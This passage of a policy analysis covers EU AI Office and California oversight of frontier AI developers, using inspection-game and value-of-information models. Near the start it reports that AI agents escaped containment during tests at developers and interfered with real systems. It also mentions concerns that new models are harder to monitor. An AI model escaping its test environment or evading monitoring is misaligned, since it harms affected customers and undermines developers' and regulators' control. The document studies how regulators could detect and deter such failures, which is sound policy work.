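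The AI Office has also opened channels that do not depend on information from the developer. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a way for companies that build on a general-purpose model to report problems. A whistleblower could tell the office about an escape that the developer had found but not reported, though the office would not learn through any of these channels about an escape that nobody had noticed.

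### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The incidents at both companies happened during tests, and the AI Act exempts research and testing before release, so lawyers dispute whether the Commission can penalise anyone for them.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He argued that lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping during tests. A company puts an AI system into service by supplying it for use, and he thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape has the same effect. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, made a related point to Soares, saying that the Act is product legislation built around the moment when something reaches the market or enters service, and is hard to apply to a model that has done neither but has still interfered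 with real systems.

The Commission reads the exemption for testing as covering the experiment itself but not damage outside it. An unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. Euronews reports that the Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

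The Commission has also taken a broader position, telling Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this reading, a developer could breach the Act by failing to assess the risk of an escape before a test, even if nothing escaped. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources likewise said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

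Scannell's reading is closer to the plain meaning of an exemption for testing, but it leaves a large gap, since a developer could repeatedly let dangerous models escape and remain outside the Act as long as it had not released them. The Commission's broader reading closes that gap but narrows the exemption considerably for the most capable models. The official's position falls between the two and is hard to reconcile with the statement to Soares, because if duties apply throughout a model's life, there is no obvious reason to wait for an escape before enforcing them.

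The AI Office would need different information under each reading. If an escape has to affect the EU for the Act to apply, the office must trace where the agents went and whom they harmed, and it cannot penalise poor containment until the containment fails. If the duties start with pre-training, the office can ask for the developer's risk assessment in advance and compare it with what the developer did. This broader reading would also bring Alder's model, which has never left the company, much closer to the Act's reach.

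Even a court that accepted the Commission's authority would have to decide what a developer should have done. Gori compared this question to one under the EU's Product Liability Directive, where a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asked whether an AI company need only say that it did not want the escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. To do that, they would need test plans, security settings and internal warnings, which only the developer and its partners are likely to have.

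The AI Office has asked questions despite the dispute, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have replied. Both companies offer models in the EU, so the office has authority over them as developers whatever the status of a particular test. It has therefore largely avoided the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe. A company that had released nothing in the EU would have better grounds to refuse to answer.

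OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to reassessing risks after serious incidents and reporting cyber incidents. Pandit suggested examining whether they kept those commitments. That would give the AI Office something more definite to check than whether an escape counts as putting a model into service. The companies could still argue that the Act underlying the Code does not apply to the tests.

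### The people who read the answers

In June 2026, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. More than 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan's July figure of 36 covers the evaluation unit and probably includes many of the same people. The rest of the 140 do other work, so the total overstates how many people are available to examine frontier models.

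The European Commission has also recruited 60 outside advisers, most of them academics, to the Scientific Panel. They can warn the office of systemic risks and advise it on how to evaluate models. The office also draws on the EU's cybersecurity agency, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model.

METR's work at Anthropic, which took roughly 28 person-weeks, gives a rough idea of what this staff could do. Reviews of that size at five frontier developers would occupy all 36 people in the evaluation unit for about four weeks, so a few deep investigations are feasible. But METR was studying one question at a company that had invited it in, while the AI Office has to cover several subjects, deal with companies' lawyers and gather evidence that could support a fine. It must also read answers from more than 30 companies, even if many of those answers are only about copyright.

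Brando Benifei, who was a lead negotiator on the AI Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims, including those about compute and test results.

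### What companies learned about the regulator's priorities

The Commission's questions became more specific during the autumn. In August it asked generally how developers secured and monitored their models. By late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their practices in response, according to a Rapporteur news report summarised by Uuk. Leaving out an incident is riskier for a company that must give a number than for one that only describes its procedures, because a single leaked or newly discovered case can show that the number was wrong.

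The question about the number of incidents also suggests that the Commission doubts incident reports are complete. It had reason to after the RubyGems case. Euronews reports that members of the Scientific Panel had warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported.

Cybersecurity is the Commission's main concern for now. Inside IT reports that Virkkunen said in her October interview that current risks were mostly in that area, though she also warned of future models that could help develop biological weapons. The agenda that the European Commission published for the Scientific Panel's October 9 special meeting covered loss of control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically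 harder to monitor. The public accounts of its questions do not mention self-improvement, which METR was investigating at Anthropic during the same months.

Those accounts also don't mention how much computing power developers devote to in-house models, or how much of the developers' own research those models do. Charnock and colleagues included both in their proposed disclosures. The recipients have seen their full questionnaires, so they have a better idea than the public of what the Commission left out.

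The requests also gave developers some idea of how the Commission chooses whom to ask. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission did not send the safety request to every developer because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. On copyright, the Commission wrote to companies that had ignored informal questions. A developer could reasonably conclude that answering informally makes a formal demand less likely, which would help the AI Office get information with little effort. But OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily and still received requests, so cooperation does not protect a company whose answers lack enough detail.

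On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The two companies therefore know a good deal about what information the AI Office wants from them, but they don't yet know whether it will use Article 92 to check their answers against the models.

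## How does uncertainty weaken enforcement?

OpenAI and Anthropic can only estimate the chance that the AI Office will check their answers. Economists usually model compliance as a decision based on such estimates. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Under this assumption, a company that cares only about its average profit complies if the probability of detection multiplied by the fine is at least as large as its gain from the violation.

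### How likely must detection be?

Under the AI Act, a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to 3% of turnover, or €600 million. If the developer could gain €150 million by skipping some safety testing and releasing a model ahead of a competitor, the fine would deter it only if it saw at least a 25% chance of having to pay. If inspections detect half of the violations in the cases they cover, the regulator has to inspect half of all cases to reach 25%. If they detect only a fifth, even inspecting every case gives only a 20% chance.

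The calculation assumes that the developer keeps its €150 million after paying the fine. If the regulator could also take away the gain, perhaps by recalling the model, a 20% chance would be enough. Damage to the company's reputation lowers that figure further. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example based on India's data protection law, in which compliance costs 100 million rupees a year and a violation risks a penalty of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. Compliance then becomes worthwhile when the combined probability of breach and detection reaches about 3%. The chapter concludes that compliance depends more on the regulator's ability to detect violations than on the size of the penalty.

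That conclusion holds only if penalties are large compared with what a company can gain, which may not be true of frontier AI. A violation worth more than €600 million to the developer in the example would be profitable even if detection were certain. Under California's SB 53, the same is true of any single violation worth more than $1 million to Alder.

Legal uncertainty makes deterrence harder because the 25% is the chance that the developer actually pays, which depends on the courts as well as on detection. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a court will accept the Commission's view that the Act covers models under test. The detection probability then has to be 50%, so if inspections find half of violations, the Commission has to inspect every case. If the Commission also cannot show how dangerous the violation was, it may obtain only half the maximum fine. Detection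 would then have to be certain, which is impossible if inspections miss half of violations.

Becker points out that detection uses up police and court time, while a larger fine costs society almost nothing. If offenders are neutral about risk, a government could therefore save money by catching fewer of them and fining each one more. The AI Act's cap on fines limits how far the EU can do this. Becker's condition also treats the probability of detection as fixed, but the regulator may inspect less once companies start to comply.

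### The inspection game

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating an opponent as if it were part of nature. Staying at home doesn't change the chance of rain, but police have less reason to patrol a road where nobody speeds.

The alternative is to model the regulator and the companies together, in what economists call an inspection game. Each inspection costs the regulator k. Catching a violation is worth B to the regulator, and inspecting a violator catches the violation with probability d. If a share v of companies violate the rule, the average inspection is worth v × d × B. Inspecting is worthwhile if this exceeds k, so v must be above k/(dB).

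A company gains G from a violation and pays a fine F if the regulator catches it. If the regulator inspects a share q of companies and an inspection detects a violation with probability d, the expected fine is q × d × F. The violation is therefore profitable on average only when q is below G/(dF).

If inspections are common enough to make every company comply, the regulator finds nothing and cuts back. Violations then become profitable again, and the regulator resumes inspections. The only stable outcome is one in which neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. If inspecting a known violator is worth the cost, and the fine is large enough to deter a company that expects an inspection, violations settle at a rate of k/(dB) and inspections at a rate of G/(dF).

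In the table, the developer's gain is still €150 million and the fine is still €600 million. An inspection costs €2 million and finds half of violations. Catching a violation is worth €40 million to the regulator.

| Change | Companies inspected | Companies that violate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| The fine doubles | 25% | 10% |
| The gain from a violation halves | 25% | 10% |
| The cost of an inspection halves | 50% | 5% |
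| Inspections find 80% of violations | 31% | 6% |
| Inspections find 30% of violations | 83% | 17% |

Doubling the fine has no effect on violations because the violation rate, k/(dB), does not depend on the fine. The higher fine makes companies more careful at first, but the regulator then finds fewer violations per inspection and inspects less, until violations return to their old level. Tsebelis applies this result to regulated industries and finds that rewards for compliance fail in the same way. To reduce violations, a government has to change the regulator's payoffs, either by making inspections cheaper or more accurate or by giving the regulator more reason to catch violators. The last two rows of the table show how poor information weakens enforcement, since less accurate inspections lead to more violations even though the regulator inspects more often.

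The result depends on the regulator not caring how large the fine is. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a version in which the inspector keeps the fine and suffers a loss from each violation it misses. In that version, a higher fine does reduce violations, because it makes inspections more rewarding. With the figures above, and a loss to the inspector equal to the company's gain, only about 0.5% of companies would violate the rule. A real agency probably falls between the two cases, since it may not keep the fine but gets public credit for a large one.

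Experiments suggest that fines deter more than Tsebelis's model predicts. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, attribute this to limits on how well people anticipate each other's moves. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, also found that fines reduced violations, although standard theory predicts this for their version of the game. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, observe that people often comply even when inspections are rare. In their own experiment, compliance responded less sharply to incentives than theory predicted. But a large developer with a legal department is likely to anticipate a regulator's behaviour better than a laboratory volunteer would.

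*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor that checks whether an AI operator has properly removed people's data from a trained model. In its analysis, higher fines improve compliance, but beyond a certain point each further increase helps less. This result falls between Becker's and Tsebelis's.

### If the regulator can commit to inspecting

Violations persist in the inspection game because the regulator stops inspecting when companies comply. Suppose instead that it could commit to inspecting slightly more than half of all companies, whatever it finds. Companies would then lose by violating the rule, so violations would fall from 10% to zero with almost the same number of inspections. A higher fine would also become useful, because it would let the regulator inspect less without losing compliance.

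von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a similar result for an inspector with a limited number of inspections. The inspector commits to a random schedule, using a "roulette wheel" or another device whose probabilities the company can verify. The inspection rate is the same as without commitment, but the company now obeys the rule for as long as any inspections remain.

Suppose a regulator can afford one inspection in two years, inspections always find violations, and the fine is four times what a company gains by violating the rule. By von Stengel's formula, the regulator should inspect in the first year with a probability of one in six, which is just high enough to make the company comply that year. If the regulator has not used its inspection by the second year, it is certain to use it, so the company complies again. If it has, the company can safely violate the rule.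 Much of the deterrence therefore comes from an inspection that the regulator has not yet carried out, which suggests that a small agency should avoid using up its whole budget early.

In practice, it is difficult for a regulator to commit to inspections. An agency that inspects for years and finds nothing may struggle to defend its budget, even if its inspections are deterring violations. A law can help by requiring inspections, but Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission decide when to evaluate a model.

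### False alarms and a small agency

Real checks also produce false positives, which the examples so far leave out. Suppose 2% of companies violate a rule, and a check finds 80% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| Of 1,000 companies | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violate the rule | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Comply | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flagged companies, about a quarter, are violators. False alarms outnumber real violations because far more companies comply than break the rules. A check that found every violator would raise the share only to 29%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 62%.

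A small agency would struggle to follow up every flag. If each of the 65 cases took as long as METR's assessment of Anthropic, they would occupy all 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit for about a year. The staff would spend three-quarters of that time on companies that had done nothing wrong. If the agency could follow up only a quarter of the flags and chose them at random, it would catch about 4 of the 20 violators. Although its check finds 80% of violations, its detection probability would be 20%, below the 25% needed to deter the developer with €20 billion in turnover.

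Successful deterrence makes flags even less reliable. If violations fell from 2% to 0.5%, only about 7% of flagged companies would be violators, so each investigation would be even less likely to find a violation. In the inspection game, a regulator that hasn't committed to keep inspecting cuts back at this point.

The agency could save time by penalising every flagged company without investigating, but it would then fine three innocent companies for every guilty one. People who decide on penalties seem reluctant to risk punishing the innocent. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants acting as judges punished suspects less often when both the fine and the uncertainty about guilt were high. They were far more averse to punishing the innocent than to letting the guilty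 go. If regulators and courts behave similarly, a very large fine could weaken deterrence when evidence is poor, because companies would expect nobody to impose it.

A check's detection rate varies with the kind of problem. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats the detection rate of a set of tests as a function of the danger's severity. An agency that knows how well its tests find minor problems may therefore know little about how well they find severe ones. Companies can also influence the rate. In one model that Kolokoltsov and colleagues review, the inspector decides how many false alarms to accept, and the inspected party then chooses the kind of violation that the inspector is least likely to notice.

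### Paying private auditors

A small agency can get help from outside auditors, but then it has to find out whether they are doing their job. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* examines an authority that sees only how many offenders its monitor catches. A low number could mean that the monitor is lax or that almost everyone complies. In this setting, raising the expected punishment can reduce deterrence because it lowers how much monitoring the authority can induce.

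*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a similar problem in AI, with a market of private regulators that the government licenses and AI companies have to use. The published version (Bova et al., 2024) calls these regulators auditors. It has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and the companies compete to bring a new capability to market. A company that skips safety measures develops faster but risks a disaster that destroys its winnings.

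Each auditor chooses whether to invest in good tools. Auditors that invest catch 60% of unsafe companies and the others catch none, but investing reduces an auditor's profit by one unit. When an auditor catches an unsafe company, the company has to slow to half the speed of a safe one. Companies see how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave, so they can choose to be safe only when a good auditor is watching. Over time, auditors and companies tend to copy their more successful peers, and the model calculates how often each combination of behaviours occurs in the long run.

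The government cannot tell good auditors from bad ones. Paying all of them a flat fee does not make them invest in good tools, because skipping the investment remains more profitable. A bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches does not sustain investment either. When an auditor invests, companies start to behave safely and there are no bounties to collect, so the auditor stops investing and companies become unsafe again. A similar problem arises in the inspection game, where successful deterrence removes the reward for inspecting.

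Bova et al. propose "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every auditor and takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. A good auditor keeps the payment when its companies behave safely, so it earns money from deterrence as well as from catching violators. The payment has to exceed the cost of investing, and in the main example it is 1.2 units. Some auditors still lapse, and some unsafe behaviour remains. Adding bounties makes the results worse, and the system breaks down if bounties make up a fifth of the payments.

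The model also has a best detection rate. If auditors find too few unsafe companies, companies still gain by cutting corners. If they find too many, companies become cautious even where the risk is so low that society would gain more from faster progress, which Bova et al. call overregulation. In their main example, a detection rate of about 60% balances the two problems.

That figure should not be a target for AI regulators, because it comes from a version in which a disaster harms only the company responsible. Bova et al. find that when disasters also harm outsiders on a large enough scale, overregulation matters much less and higher detection rates become worthwhile. Laws such as SB 53 are aimed at disasters of that kind. Bova et al. also doubt that auditors could easily achieve high detection rates for flaws in new technology, so the rate is more likely to be too low than too high.

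### A handful of very large developers

Parts of the model fit frontier AI well. Companies know a lot about the quality of their auditors. For example, Anthropic decided what METR could see, so it knew which of its activities METR could check. A slowdown may also be a more realistic penalty than a ban because, as Bova et al. note, governments have rarely managed to exclude powerful companies from markets they already dominate.

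The model's assumption of 50 companies fits AI development less well. When Bova et al. reduce the number to about ten, vigilant incentives still help, but less. Companies behave more erratically, and fewer auditors invest where society most needs them to. Bova et al. warn that auditing may then not be enough. Having only ten auditors makes no difference to the results, although the model leaves out competition between auditors.

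A large developer is also unlikely to learn mainly by copying its peers, and Bova et al. concede that such companies may plan further ahead. This matters less for their main result, because auditors still invest under vigilant incentives and not under bounties when they solve the game for fully rational players. But a company that plans ahead might also try to win over its auditor. If being first to market is valuable enough, the company could offer rewards larger than any government payment, which the model leaves out.

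The hardest assumption to meet is that the government can discover what an auditor missed. With an in-house model like Alder's, the government may learn nothing, and a careless auditor would keep its payment. If the government discovers only a quarter of the violations that auditors miss, a careless auditor keeps three-quarters of the payment on average. The payment then has to be more than four times the cost of investing, whereas before it only had to exceed that cost. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an oversight institution that would evaluate auditors, withdraw their accreditation and fine them for serious failures. Such a body could check how auditors work, but it would still need its own access to developers to find what auditors had missed.

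Alder's model would also go unaudited, because in the market Bova et al. describe, companies need an auditor only if they want to deploy their systems.

The inspection game also changes when there are only a few developers. A regulator that deals with the same five companies every year can build a reputation for inspecting them, which makes its commitment to inspect easier to believe, though the companies also learn how it works. It may be able to afford to inspect all five, in which case the quality of its inspections matters more than their number. The developer with €20 billion in turnover would still gain on average by skipping the tests if each inspection had less than a 25% chance of detecting the violation.

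## When does spending on information pay off?

A regulator can improve its inspections by paying for better tests, more staff or closer access to developers. Whether this is worth the money depends on what the regulator or a company would do differently as a result.

### The value of a test

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to allow the release of a new model that it thinks has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cause $1 billion in harm, and halting a safe one would waste $150 million. Without more information, the regulator should allow the release, because the expected loss from allowing it is $100 million (10% of $1 billion), while the expected loss from halting it is $135 million (90% of $150 million).

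Now suppose a test detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the regulator halts only flagged models, its expected loss falls from 100 to 33.5. The test is therefore worth 66.5, and the regulator should run it if the combined cost to the regulator and the developer is less than that.

| Policy | Expected harm from dangerous models | Expected cost of needless halts | Total loss |
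|---|---|---|---|
| Allow without testing | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Halt without testing | 0 | 135 | 135 |
| Use a test that finds 80% | 20 | 13.5 | 33.5 |
| Use a test that finds 40% | 60 | 13.5 | 73.5 |

The test is valuable because its result can change the decision. With these figures, halting the release is better than allowing it whenever the chance of danger is above about 13%. A flag raises that chance from 10% to 47%, so the regulator halts the release. A clean result lowers it to about 2%, so the regulator allows the release.

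The same test would be worthless if half of all such models were dangerous. A clean result would still leave an 18% chance of danger, so the regulator would halt the model whatever the test found. The test would also be worthless if only one model in a thousand were dangerous, because even a flagged model would have less than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

Information is also worth less to a regulator that has few ways to act on it. California cannot halt a release under SB 53, so a test would have to justify its cost in some other way, perhaps by supporting a fine or persuading the legislature to change the law.

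### When companies respond to the test

The example so far assumes a fixed detection rate, but developers may change their behaviour once they know about the test. If they adapt and the test finds only 40% of dangerous models, its value drops from 66.5 to 26.5, so a test that costs 30 would no longer be worth running. An agency that sets its budget using results from developers who did not expect the test could easily overspend.

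Developers might also respond by making their models safer. Suppose the test still finds 80% of dangerous models, but developers who expect it fix half of their dangerous models beforehand. The chance that a model is dangerous falls to 5%, and the expected loss with the test is about 24, down from the original 100. The test is then worth about 76, before subtracting what developers spent on the fixes.

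Most of that benefit would be hard to see in the agency's records. An official who looked only at the models developers submitted would estimate a loss of 50 without the test and would value the test at about 26. The remaining 50 of the benefit comes from models that developers fixed before the test and that it never flagged.

Economists call an investment strategic when its value depends on how others respond. Here the same test is worth about 26 or 76 depending on what developers do, so a regulator needs to predict their response before deciding how much to spend. A regulator known to be able to detect violations can deter them before it has found any. *Inducing Good Behavior via Reputation* extends this idea with a mathematical model in which a regulator's reputation eventually makes those it regulates comply, at no cost to the regulator.

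Financial regulators face a related problem, known as the Lucas critique. Patterns in past data can break down after a policy changes because people respond to the new policy. Clayton and Coppola (2026), in *The Optimal Use of AI in Financial Regulation*, find that AI predictions can still improve welfare because they help regulators target their interventions more precisely. The predictions work best when combined with an understanding of how the market works. This suggests that information is less valuable to an AI regulator when people adapt to its policies, but may still have some value.

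### Why a little monitoring can achieve nothing

Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, study a company that can respond to a penalty by changing the form of its violation. The regulator moves first and commits to a detection technology. The company then decides whether to engage in the harmful conduct. If the regulator detects the conduct and penalises the company, the company can stop, or it can pay to redesign the conduct into a modified violation that the regulator has to detect again.

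Penalties in the model have an upper limit, so the regulator cannot deter every violation simply by threatening an enormous fine. Jin and colleagues find three possible equilibria, or stable outcomes:

- **Full compliance.** The company never starts the harmful conduct.
- **Harm until recognition.** The company carries on until the regulator recognises the violation, and then stops.
- **Persistent redesign.** The company replaces each violation that the regulator recognises with a new version, so the harm continues.

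AI tools can help the regulator move the company from "persistent redesign" to "harm until recognition", but only if the regulator invests more than a certain amount. Below that amount, extra monitoring may add to the regulator's workload without reducing total harm.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how this can happen. A company earns €10 million a month from a harmful practice. Each time the regulator recognises the practice, the company pays a €30 million fine, and redesigning the practice costs another €20 million. A new version is profitable if the regulator takes more than five months to recognise it. The first version needs no redesign, so it is profitable after three months.

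| Time to recognise each version | What the company does | Cases in a year | Months of harm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Keeps redesigning | 1 | 12 |
| 6 months | Keeps redesigning | 2 | 12 |
| 4 months | Stops after the first case | 1 | 4 |
| 2 months | Never starts | 0 | 0 |

An agency that paid to cut its recognition time from twelve months to six would handle twice as many cases but prevent no harm, because the company would pay more in fines without ever stopping the practice. Cutting the time to four months would prevent eight months of harm in the first year and leave the agency with fewer cases.

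Companies can use AI too, and Jin and colleagues find that if it makes redesign cheaper, the regulator has to invest more to deter them. In the example, suppose AI cuts the cost of a redesign from €20 million to €5 million. A new version then recovers its cost after three and a half months, so a regulator that takes four months to recognise each one again has to pursue redesigns all year, with three cases instead of one.

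In this example, raising the fine from €30 million to €45 million would help the regulator, because the company would stop after its first case even if recognition took six months. The regulator has already committed to its technology, so it cannot undo the effect of the higher fine by inspecting less, as it does in the inspection game. A legislature may therefore be able to choose between paying for faster recognition and allowing larger fines, although a company might earn more from the violation than the law allows the regulator to take.

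The workload problem gets worse if people have to review what an AI tool flags. Jin and colleagues conclude that when reviewers are scarce, the tool's false-positive rate matters as much as how intensively it looks for violations. For example, an agency might monitor 1,000 companies, of which 50 are breaking a rule, but have only enough staff to review 49 flags.

| Tool | Real violations flagged | False positives | Violations confirmed by 49 reviews |
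|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 60% of violations, wrongly flags 2% of other companies | 30 | 19 | 30 |
| Finds 90% of violations, wrongly flags 10% of other companies | 45 | 95 | About 16 |

If staff choose which flags to review at random, the agency would confirm about half as many violations with the more sensitive tool. Spending on reviewers, or on a better way to rank the flags, might therefore achieve more than spending on detection.

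*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article that uses a similar framework, distinguishes detection from recognition, because an agency may have data on a new practice without realising that it is an old violation in another form. The article argues that enforcement depends on how quickly agencies learn to recognise new patterns. It focuses on competition law, where companies can use algorithms to keep prices high in ways that look different each time, but extends the argument to phishing, robocalls and investment scams. It argues that frustration with case-by-case enforcement does not automatically justify broad rules in advance, and argues for making existing agencies more adaptive instead.

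Scams fit the model better than frontier AI does because they are numerous and change constantly. A frontier developer is easier to identify and has more to lose, but its in-house AI models can change daily, so recognition could still be slow.

A real agency cannot learn from the theory where its threshold lies, and its caseload is a poor guide. In the example, two cases a year could look like progress over one, although the harm is the same. A small trial of a monitoring programme could also fail even though a larger programme would have worked. This is a particular problem for agencies with tight budgets. *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (2026) argues that the US Congress does not give civil enforcement agencies the resources they need. These agencies may therefore be more likely to make partial investments that create extra work but deter little.

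### The case for investing early

An agency cannot hire trained staff or get access to a developer's computers on the day it discovers a problem. Suppose it makes one release decision a year, like the one in the earlier example, and needs two years to prepare to run the 80% test. If it starts preparing only after learning that it needs the test, it will make two decisions without the test, which adds 133 to its expected loss.

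Building the capacity early is worthwhile at any cost up to 133 if the agency has a 50% chance of ever needing the test, but only up to about 15 if the chance is 10%. People may therefore disagree about early investment because they disagree about how likely dangerous models are, even if they agree about how well the tests work.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that waiting could do far more harm than a couple of badly informed decisions. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI development later, even if they agreed that they should.

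| How hard to reverse | Number of developments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | Progress in algorithms; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | The spread of chips that governments cannot track; society's dependence on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept international checks |

Timing matters so much in this argument because a model is much easier to control before it is trained. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Training also leaves many copies of the model's weights on different machines, and nobody has found a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted them all. A government that learns of a planned training run can try to stop it, but one that learns of the model a year later may have to monitor every computer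 that could run it.

Barnett also argues that no clear warning will come before it is too late. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and until a developer trains a model, nobody knows what it will be able to do. A government that waits for proof might therefore get it only after the damage is irreversible.

Barnett recommends that governments prepare, at a minimum, by requiring developers to report their models' capabilities, their incidents and their stocks of chips, and by protecting whistleblowers. Governments could go further with outside audits, interviews with staff and permanent inspectors like those at US nuclear plants. Barnett also recommends building location tracking into new chips and developing ways to tell whether chips are training a model or running one. He expects these measures to cost relatively little today.

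The argument is strongest for measures that take a long time to build and are useful under many kinds of rules, such as trained inspectors and basic reporting. It is harder to use for setting the size of the budget, because if nobody can see the point of no return, the same reasoning would justify acting early in any year, at almost any price. Barnett also acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that officials would struggle to judge risk from the scores. In the worked example, this would mean buying a test without knowing whether it finds 80% of dangerous models or 10%.

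The proposals also assume that the government wants a high degree of certainty. Barnett concedes that comprehensive monitoring of training may not suit rules based mainly on legal liability or on reports under companies' own safety frameworks. California's SB 53 relies largely on such reports, so the state could accept much of the reasoning and still decide that tracking every chip was unnecessary.

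### Cost, intrusion and the case for waiting

Opponents of new rules argue that the costs are immediate and fall unevenly. The International Center for Law & Economics points to the fixed costs of legal review and documentation, which large companies can absorb more easily than small ones. It also argues that existing laws on deception, discrimination and unsafe products already cover most harms from AI. That argument is less persuasive for models that companies use only in-house, since consumer protection law may not apply to a danger the company has made no promises about.

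Early information-gathering can also be intrusive, and some of Barnett's measures would affect people who have done nothing risky. For example, governments would discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer those buyers towards renting computing power, so that the chips stayed in a few large data centres. A chip with tamper-resistant location tracking would work only if its location was confirmed. Officials who collect model weights or records of training methods would have to protect them from theft, because a leak could spread the capabilities that worry them.

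Waiting might make oversight cheaper. An article in Lawfare argues that AI will eventually automate much of the work of complying with regulations, and that premature or overly burdensome rules could delay the systems that would do this work. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents.

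If an agency's costs fell at that rate, monitoring that took €13 million of computing this year would take €1 million next year. But real savings would probably be much smaller. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to AI's market price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) estimates that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved over a year, and that the price per completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models process much more text for each task. The price per task matters to an agency because it needs completed investigations, which it also has to pay people to check.

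Cheaper AI would also help companies by making violations cheaper to redesign. The agency would gain from waiting only if its costs fell faster than theirs. It could also spread its spending over time, for instance through staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few users before making it widely available.

### Information that goes out of date

Even good information loses value as developers retrain their models. A test that found 80% of the dangers in the original model might find only 40% of those in the current version. Its value would then drop from 66.5 to 26.5, the same drop as if the company had deliberately adapted to the test. An agency with one thorough report from January may therefore be worse informed in June than an agency that runs a simpler check every month.

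Compute thresholds also go out of date, though more slowly. A threshold of 10^26 operations is based on a judgement about what a model trained with that much compute can do. As methods and data improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute.

The 13-fold figure covers the cost of running models and doesn't directly measure how much compute training requires. The figure still matters for thresholds because developers can often get better answers from a model by letting it work for longer. As running a model becomes cheaper, more developers can afford to do this with a model that falls below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that they all depend on training compute and that none places a duty on the compute used to run a model afterwards.

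Training is also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The table applies these rates to a capability that today needs 10^26 operations, California's threshold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 |
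|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | About 3.3 years |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | About 7 months |

At the central rate, within two years a developer could match a model at California's threshold with a hundredth of the compute, which is a tenth of the EU threshold. Other estimates differ widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of 3-fold a year, so a training run that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 needed about 1,000 in 2024. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by looking at the models that match each level of capability with the least compute.

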